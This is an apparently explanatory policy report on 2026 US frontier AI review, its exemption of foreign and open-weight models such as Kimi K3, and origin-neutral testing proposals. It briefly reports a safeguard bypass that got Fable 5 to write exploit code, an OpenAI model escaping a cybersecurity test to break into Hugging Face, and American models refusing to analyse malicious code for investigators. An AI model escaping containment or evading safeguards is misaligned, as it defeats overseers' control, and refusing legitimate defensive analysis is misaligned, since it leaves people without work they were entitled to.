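# Applying US frontier AI safety review to foreign models: origin-neutral rules and their enforcement

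## The US review of frontier models and who is outside it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Since June 2026, US government agencies have been able to examine some of them before release under a voluntary procedure, mainly to learn how well they can break into computers. According to press reports, the procedure covers models that American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep on their own servers. It leaves out models that anyone can download, including the strongest Chinese models.

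One proposed remedy is a rule that covers every sufficiently capable model, whatever country its developer works in. Such a rule is fairly easy to write but hard to enforce against a model file that a company in Beijing has already put on the internet. The difficulty comes from what the file is and who handles it.

### Weights and the people who handle them

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the file and sells access through its own service or licensed partners, such as cloud companies. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the file. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls that shorthand imprecise because their developers usually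 don't release the training data or code.

For safety policy, closed and open-weight models differ mostly in how much control the developer keeps after release. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, monitor for abuse, tighten safeguards quickly and, if necessary, shut the model off. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

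Once weights are public, other parties can distribute, run or alter the model. A *host* stores the file for download or runs the model for paying customers. Examples include the repository Hugging Face and cloud providers. A *deployer* is a business or agency that builds the model into its own products or operations, such as a bank that uses it in a customer-service tool. Either may be working with a *derivative*, a model made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise altering another model's weights.

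*Distillation* is a different process, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The developer needs a great many of the original's answers but not its weights, so it can distil a closed model by being, or posing as, a heavy customer. The new model may behave a lot like the original but shares none of its weights.

### Three things "origin-neutral" can mean

People who want the same rules for every developer may have quite different properties in mind.

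A rule can be origin-neutral in three senses. It has *neutral wording* if its text never mentions nationality and its duties depend on what a model can do or how its developer made it. It has *neutral reach* if the authorities can enforce it on everyone it covers. It has *neutral effect* if domestic and foreign developers bear similar burdens.

Suppose Congress required the developer of any model above some capability level, American or foreign, to hand it over for testing 30 days before release. If a laboratory in Beijing ignored the requirement and faced no penalty, it could release its model while its American competitors waited out their 30 days. A neutrally worded rule can therefore favour foreign developers when nobody can enforce it abroad.

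A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release would add little burden for closed developers, who can already do that, but would amount to a ban for open-weight developers. If most of the capable open-weight developers are Chinese, the rule would fall mainly on Chinese companies even though it never mentions China.

### What the June order sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is short, and Section 3, which covers frontier models, is less than a page long.

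Under it, the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August, to build two things.

Section 3 first calls for a classified benchmarking process to test models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Section 3 deals only with hacking and does not cover biological weapons, loss of control or any other danger.

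A developer cannot look up the threshold, so it has to ask whether its model is covered. The other piece, a voluntary framework, lets it ask the government while the model is still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The two can then work together to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to help harden critical infrastructure.

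The order's 30 days run up to the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many press accounts say they run up to public release, which would normally come later. The order thus describes a staged release, to the government first and selected companies next, and sets no timetable for release to the general public.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This limits only what officials may do under Section 3. Another clause preserves the powers that departments hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers on a frontier model ten days later.

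Developers face no penalty for declining to take part in the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". It also says that gaps could open if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

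Section 3 of the order refers to "AI developers" and "AI models" without distinguishing between American and foreign developers or between open and closed weights. The opening statement of purpose emphasizes American talent and theft by adversaries, but the operative text would allow a Chinese laboratory to ask the US government to assess its unreleased model. Doing so would let the NSA inspect the model, which may be why the drafters saw no need to rule it out. The restriction to American closed models came later, with the framework.

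### What came out in August

The White House completed its AI framework by the deadline but declined to release it publicly. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official confirming on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a wider group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

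Outsiders know of the contents through people who were in or near that meeting and would not give their names. The fullest account, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the government wants submissions only from makers of closed American models that show state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity capabilities on benchmarks, and that open-weight models, including Nvidia's, are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) in POLITICO reported much the same from three anonymous sources, who said that the vetting concentrates on the top products of US developers and does not apply to open-weight models. The agreement is only partly reassuring, since both newspapers may have been talking to the same few attendees.

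Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework includes an explicit statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their developers release them. That statement alone would not exempt open-weight developers from showing the government a model before release. The broader claim that open models are outside the review altogether rests on the anonymous descriptions. Only the framework's text could settle which account is right, and it has not been published.

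If those descriptions are accurate, the framework excludes models with open weights and, separately, models from non-American developers. Much of the commentary treats these two exclusions as one. Nvidia's open models are excluded only because their weights are open, while a Chinese model offered only as an online service would be excluded because of its developer's nationality. Dropping the open-weight exemption would therefore bring Nvidia's open models under review but still leave out every Chinese laboratory.

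Even among closed American models, it is unclear which ones the review covers. Ramkumar's sources expected it to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought it might not cover Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. They also worried that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

The White House has chosen to keep the framework secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process and lets officials decide who learns the threshold, but it does not classify the framework. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three people who said the White House had no plan to release it; the White House would not comment. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. By September a coalition from left and right was asking for publication. *A secret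 AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Although the order is public, the scheme's neutrality is hard to judge without the framework, which determines who gets a request to submit.

### Why American laboratories take part

A voluntary scheme with no penalties might seem easy to ignore. American developers have a recent reason not to.

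Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026, a week after the order. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and was available only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

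The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had tried the same tasks on other models, and that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

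Anthropic was defending its own product, and the comparison covers only one reported bypass, so it is weak evidence of what Fable 5 could do if someone broke its safeguards more thoroughly. But if the comparison holds, the government took an American model off the market over behaviour that a Chinese model, which stayed available, could reproduce. A capability rule that applied regardless of origin would have covered both models or neither.

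The letter had an unusual legal basis. It was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds: a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about items that might reach foreign military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

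Mayer Brown found both applications novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model as a controlled item. The department had also advised, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if it already had them. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Commerce's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the action had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

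The shutdown ended through negotiation, before any court had tested those grounds. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests.

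Anthropic had also promised to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises these terms, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick added that the department could bring the restrictions back if the company fell short.

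On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and it held back the public launch until 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." Later in July, Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. By August, Ramkumar was reporting that industry executives thought it risky to bypass the review, especially if someone later raised safety concerns about a model.

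Fear of another letter is probably only part of the explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Anthropic says it had done nearly two years of such work before the dispute. Anthropic objected to the process rather than to government review itself, and it asked for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers". But declining voluntary review has been riskier since June, because developers now know that Commerce has used a compulsory route, with immediate effect.

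That threat depends on where the company is and how it sells its model. Anthropic is an American company that ran its models on infrastructure it could turn off and sold access worldwide, so a licence requirement for foreign users immediately and seriously hurt its business. None of this applies to Moonshot. Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, while Moonshot's weights come in from abroad. Once the weights are published, suspending a service would not end access, because other people have copies on their own machines. Lutnick's agreement with Anthropic has force because he reserved the power to reimpose controls, but that power would not work against Moonshot.

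One of Axios' unnamed sources said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that."

Moonshot does have something to lose in the United States, because it sells access to its models for dollars and relies on a repository with American operations to distribute them. But the measures that would take this away are unlike a quiet invitation to submit a model for testing. They would act on the host or the customer, or would single out Moonshot by name.

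### Kimi K3

In mid-July, two weeks before the framework was due, Moonshot released a Chinese open model that was not far behind the frontier. Without such a model, the question of who is outside the review might have stayed a technicality.

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online as a service on 16 July. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, that can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once. Moonshot reported that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models it tested.

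Independent rankings were in line with that. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a paper comparing K3's debut with that of R1, an earlier Chinese open model, notes that K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks that models carry out on their own. The paper also stresses K3's price, which was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. R1 had been the cheap alternative, but Moonshot was plainly not selling K3 as a discount substitute.

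*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) noted at the launch that K3 was available only through Moonshot and that nobody else could inspect or modify it. That changed eleven days later, on 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face as promised. Until then K3 was in effect a closed model, but on the reported terms the American review would still not have covered it, because it was not American. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), and Moonshot recommends running the model on a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Most people who use K3 will do so through a company that can afford the hardware.

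The US government first objected to how Moonshot had built K3. Within a week of the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that the evidence was missing, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

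The timing casts some doubt on the accusation but doesn't refute it. Because of the export controls, Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about eighteen days in total when K3 launched. That is a short time to collect answers, train on them and release a model, though it might be long enough for a late round of fine-tuning.

By 28 July, the argument had moved on to whether the United States should ban Chinese open models outright (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). The meeting where officials explained that open models were exempt took place a week later.

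Whether K3 would count as a "covered frontier model" is a separate, open question. The order's threshold concerns only offensive hacking, which Moonshot's published launch results do not test. They measure software engineering, office work and the reading of images. Skill at long programming tasks probably goes along with skill at finding flaws in code, but a model can be near the frontier in one and some way behind in the other. POLITICO's reporters wrote in August that open models did not yet match the most advanced capabilities of the top American ones. The NSA may know where K3 falls on its scale, but it has not said so publicly.

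### The wrong tool, or an advantage for competitors

Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, thinks the complaint about Chinese models misunderstands the framework. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," he told Axios (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models). The framework is a way for companies and the government to cooperate before a release. Restricting the use of Chinese models is, in his words, "an access and procurement fight", which officials were still negotiating separately. The administration was also considering other measures, from liability rules for hosts to trade blacklists.

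Others think the framework could help Chinese competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that leaving out open models might give their Chinese developers a "boost", which he doubted the administration intended. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed to the "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, and concluded that the administration seemed to fear a closed American oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Some circumstantial evidence supports Chan's reading of the motive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an advocate of open models, had seen both Lutnick and Trump in the week before the August meeting, and Nvidia staff attended it.

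Hoefer seems to have the stronger argument about what the exemption itself does, which is better understood as helping Nvidia than as helping Beijing. If the White House had asked every American developer to submit its models, open or closed, Nvidia would face a review of up to 30 days before each major release and Moonshot would not. That would put the American open-weight developers best placed to compete with Chinese companies at a disadvantage.

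The asymmetry that Venkatasubramanian and Chan worry about still exists, because the review covers closed American models and no foreign ones. Fable 5 lost 19 days to government intervention and GPT-5.6 lost about two weeks. Both delays preceded the framework, so they may overstate the delay a settled, routine review would cause. Stricter safeguards are a continuing burden. When Fable 5's safety classifiers flag a request, it hands the request to a weaker Anthropic model. In a footnote to its benchmark tables, Moonshot says this happened on 35% of the tasks in one long software-engineering test, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. Anthropic chose to set those classifiers cautiously before the government intervened, so the framework is not solely responsible, but customers comparing Fable 5 with Moonshot's model will still see the difference.

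Hall reports that in the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate using commercial American models, they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Hall also cites a Mozilla report that in August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. OpenRouter's users are likely to be more price-conscious and more willing to switch than the average business, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of overall AI use. But it suggests that customers who can switch away from American models are already comfortable doing so.

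The gap is also a problem for the security argument for the review. The NSA sees a model early so that defenders get a head start before attackers have the same abilities. If an equally strong open model appears some months later, outside any review and with safeguards that users can remove, the head start lasts only those months. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, goes further and doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities at all. That seems to undervalue a delay of months, which is useful to someone patching a hospital's software. How much time the review gives defenders depends on how closely open models are following closed ones in hacking specifically, and the government has classified its measurements of that.

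## Proposals to test every capable model, wherever it was made

Within two months of the June order, the heads of three American AI companies, the Treasury Secretary and several members of Congress had backed plans for more permanent checks of frontier models. Some of these plans would treat a Chinese open-weight model like an American closed one, at least on paper. None had become law by early December 2026.

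The most detailed plans come from companies with a stake in the outcome. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell closed models that compete with Kimi K3, so a rule that slowed or shut out open-weight rivals would help their business even if it did nothing for safety.

### The plans

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the plan that drew the most attention. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body funded largely by industry and overseen by the federal government. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and class any model that scored above its thresholds as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before it could go on the US market. Examiners would measure skill in hacking and biology,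 and look for signs that a model was deceiving people or working around its guardrails. Hassabis wrote that the scheme "could apply to Frontier-class models no matter their country of origin", open or closed. It would exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities. He wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

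Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been working on a similar proposal. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Officials had sped up their work after K3 appeared, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, which the administration had not published. Bloomberg's reporters could not establish what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do, and they reported nothing about foreign developers. Bessent has said separately that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that no detailed American standards existed.

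OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. It asks Congress to require an evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would run the evaluations once it had enough staff and expertise. In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman also proposed a US-led international forum, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. This leverage would be weaker against China, which builds its own models, than against countries that depend on American ones.

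In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed safety tests. In a framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) set out duties for developers above certain thresholds for computing power and for revenue or research spending. In a post on Chinese open models, which Anthropic published in late July, Amodei opposed banning them and asked instead for mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He also welcomed recent industry proposals that would apply regardless of country of origin.

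By autumn Amodei wanted the whole field to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and a controlled pace at the frontier. For China, he relied on diplomacy and on export controls that restrict its supply of chips. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. Safety advocates had already criticised the company in October over a leaked draft bill that they thought would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

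In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft provides for private "independent verification organizations" and a three-year bar on state laws that regulate how developers build models, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). They then introduced the FRONTIER Act, as the Office of Rep. Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. This bill also relies on private verifiers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July and lists it as pending in committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses by then, as the newsletter writer Parekh notes in *AI* (2026).

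| Plan | Models covered | Who tests | After a failed or refused test | Foreign developer that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Any above its benchmark thresholds, open or closed | The new body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nothing at first; later, exclusion from the US market | No provision beyond that exclusion |
| Treasury plan | Not public | A regulator reporting to the SEC | Not public | Not public |
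| OpenAI's blueprint | "The most capable frontier models"; no threshold given | CAISI | After a bad result, the developer may still release but must publish the findings; no stated penalty for refusal | No rule for the developer; federal agencies would stop using its untested systems on their devices |
| Anthropic's June framework | Models of developers above compute and money thresholds | The developer, with an independent evaluator checking | Fines that scale with global revenue; optional powers to halt releases | Nothing in the developer duties |
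| Amodei's July post for Anthropic | All "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed | Not specified | Not specified | Testing must be global, China included; no mechanism |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above a compute threshold, with heavier duties for richer developers | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the richest | Daily fines; emergency suspension orders | Duties may reach it through "foreign commerce" |

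### What refusing would cost

OpenAI's plan has the softest consequences. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan (2026) calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology. CAISI would therefore need enough staff to keep pace with every frontier release, but it has not been stable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026).

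One measure in the blueprint would work without a foreign developer's cooperation. Federal agencies would ban untested frontier systems from their own devices and, in sensitive settings, stop buying products that rely on them. The government can enforce these rules because they apply to its own devices and purchases. OpenAI also wants evaluators to judge each system as deployed, with its safeguards, rather than the bare model. An American cloud company could therefore presumably add its own filters to K3 and submit the result, whether or not Moonshot took part. A pass would show that the company's service was fit for government use, but it would give officials little information about what someone could do with the raw weights.

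The fines proposed in Anthropic's framework would hurt Anthropic itself, because they grow with a company's worldwide revenue and the government could collect them. A laboratory with no American assets could refuse to pay. The framework would require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, which Anthropic offers as a safeguard against favouritism by the agency, but it has no matching provision for a developer that the agency can't reach.

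Of these proposals, only the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has definitions precise enough to test on a real case. It defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model. In American law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries, so Moonshot, which sells K3 to Americans, seems to qualify. A laboratory that only gave its weights away would have a better argument that it falls outside the definition, but that argument might still fail. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", which describes an open-weight release quite well and doesn't require a sale.

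The bill would then require less of Moonshot than its title suggests, because it includes no general government test before release. Developers above the bill's first financial threshold must write and publish their own safety frameworks, hire outside auditors every year, and file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department. The fine for operating a frontier model without a current statement is $10,000 a day, and most other violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate. Moonshot may well fall short of both figures, though Alibaba might not. The threshold doesn't mention nationality, but for now the closest scrutiny would fall mostly on American companies.

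The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the order also covers derivatives that anyone makes by altering the model's weights. It binds other people who know about it and act "in concert or participation" with the developer. That phrase might cover an American host that kept distributing a suspended model. But courts usually read similar language in injunctions as aimed at people who help a defendant evade an order, and a host acting on its own account could argue that it wasn't helping the developer do that.

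A bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day would be harder on open-weight developers. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Unless the bill makes an exception for open weights, it would come close to prohibiting their release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were meanwhile negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

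### How FINRA makes brokers comply

Hassabis and the Treasury both took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms and licenses the people who work in them. Its members fund it through fees, and the SEC supervises it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

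Membership is effectively mandatory, even though people call this self-regulation. With narrow exceptions, federal securities law requires any firm that trades for the public to belong to a registered securities association, which for almost every firm means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels loses the right to do business. It can't easily continue in secret, because completing a trade requires an exchange, a clearing house and a bank, all of which regulators also supervise.

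An AI standards body would need similar leverage over developers, and Hassabis proposes using access to the US market. Congress would probably have to provide the legal authority. Kahn notes that the SEC already has statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them, which may explain why the Treasury plan includes it. But that authority concerns securities firms, and AI models are not securities.

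If Congress passed such a law and Moonshot declined the test, Moonshot would have to stop selling its paid service to Americans. This part of its business most resembles brokerage, with customers, invoices and payments that the government can interrupt. American cloud companies would also have to stop offering K3, because they would be deploying an unapproved model in the US market. K3 needs so much hardware that most American users would be using it through one of these companies.

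The remaining users are harder to reach. An engineer could download the weights from a server in another country and run them, or a smaller compressed derivative, on private machines, with no sale involved and no account to close. An attacker in a third country would never deal with the US market. If the United States excludes an open-weight developer, the developer loses income but the model keeps circulating, whereas FINRA stops a broker's risky trading by expelling the broker.

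Kahn suggests, more hopefully, that demanding American standards could become the world's. Many countries' drug regulators already rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. But drug companies make money by selling drugs, so they have a strong incentive to win approval in a rich market. A laboratory that gives away its best model may have other goals, such as adoption, reputation or its government's favour. China's president, Xi Jinping, promoted open-source AI in a major speech in July, so a Chinese laboratory has some reason to keep publishing its models whatever the US government does.

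Amodei's case against banning Chinese models also weakens the case for using loss of market access as a penalty. In his July post, he argued that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, since the people who carry those out "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A law that shuts untested models out of the US market would impose the same ban on any developer that refuses the test. Such a law has to be defended on the grounds that developers will take the test to avoid exclusion. It becomes a trade barrier if they won't, but if most of them will, the threat is useful even though exclusion itself protects Americans from very little.

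### The case for ignoring origin

The main argument for neutrality is that a model gives an attacker the same help wherever it was made. In a small example of this, a Chinese model in Anthropic's June tests reproduced the exploit that had taken Fable 5 offline. Amodei adds that open weights may carry more risk than closed ones, regardless of country, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. If so, a review that exempts foreign open-weight models would miss the models for which a check before release matters most.

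Exempting foreign models also rewards their developers by sparing them delays like those to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Developers can also change their nationality fairly easily. A company can train a model in one country, incorporate in another and publish from a third, and a rule based on the developer's address would encourage it to do so. Hiding a model's capabilities from a competent tester is harder.

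Unlike a ban, a neutral rule also gives a Chinese laboratory a way to comply. That could matter to a company that wants American customers and has a reasonably safe model.

The argument covers misuse and accidents, but Amodei's chief worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. He points out that the most dangerous of these models might go straight to the Chinese military and never reach the public. Kahn makes the same point about models that any state builds for its own use. A test that developers take before entering a market would miss these models, even if its wording were origin-neutral.

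### The burden on American firms

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, called K3 "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. His complaint is strongest against the early, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. American laboratories would take part because they have to consider their relations with the US government, but Moonshot would have little reason to. The scheme would therefore burden only American laboratories until testing became mandatory, even though its rules were neutral. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing. Hassabis says only that formalisation "could quickly follow".

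The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if people can find much the same information elsewhere, but another foundation model doesn't count as a source. In June, Anthropic's defence was that rival models, including a Chinese one, could do what Fable 5 had done. Under this bill, an American developer apparently could not use the exclusion by showing that K3 already gives the same answer to anyone who downloads it. This rule makes some sense, because otherwise each developer could excuse its model by pointing to the others. But an American company could face restrictions over information that anyone could still get from another model.

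Supporters can reply that the extra burden is modest. The leading American laboratories already submit models under the June order, so a 30-day review would add little for them. They might also benefit, because a trusted certificate could help them sell to banks and foreign governments. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy make roughly this point in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, where they describe a well-built standard as a badge of quality. Neither point helps much when a customer wants the cheapest capable model and doesn't care about certificates. The burden objection seems right, but it mostly supports keeping the test short and finding some leverage over American hosts.

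### Whether testing protects the incumbents

Sacks has also warned, Axios reports, that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture, in which rules nominally meant for safety protect the largest companies from competition. But according to Kahn, Sacks thought Hassabis's testing idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation.

As Axios notes, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis proposes exempting all models below the frontier. But a successful start-up will eventually cross that threshold, and would then face audits and evaluations that Khan compares to a tollbooth. Whether it could afford them depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI's blueprint leaves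 both questions open.

FINRA's enforcement record is also open to criticism. Kahn reports that a former enforcement chief thought its fines were too low, and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply fully. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. A consultancy that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that deserved the label, though its count may be high because it has clients who sue brokers.

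Those failures involve a regulator that was lenient with its members. An AI body could also treat outsiders harshly, a particular concern for foreign developers. Under Hassabis's plan, Moonshot would hand an unreleased model to an organisation funded by its American competitors, which would decide whether Moonshot could sell in the United States. Nguyen and her co-authors expect even allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as an arbiter, and a company in Beijing would surely be more reluctant.

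Nguyen and colleagues propose that no industry money go to the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could fund shared testing equipment, and institutions with a public-interest record would run the evaluations. Allied governments would have reserved seats. This would address much of the capture problem, but not all of it, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan writes that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime", and she considers influence over the benchmarks the most durable source of leverage in OpenAI's blueprint.

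OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in their self-interest. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that provided for independent testing every six months and lawsuits by the state attorney general, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios. OpenAI's federal blueprint protects a developer's freedom to release models, which suits a company that releases often. Anthropic's includes penalties that would apply to Anthropic itself. If the two companies were simply trying to keep competitors out, they would probably have agreed on how strict the rules should be.

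### Whether open release helps defenders

Many technology companies signed an open letter in July arguing that broad access to capable models helps people build safeguards and defend themselves. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument, since it used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse an attack after American models had refused. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would also be a "big problem for doing research", because people can study and modify open-weight models far more freely than closed ones.

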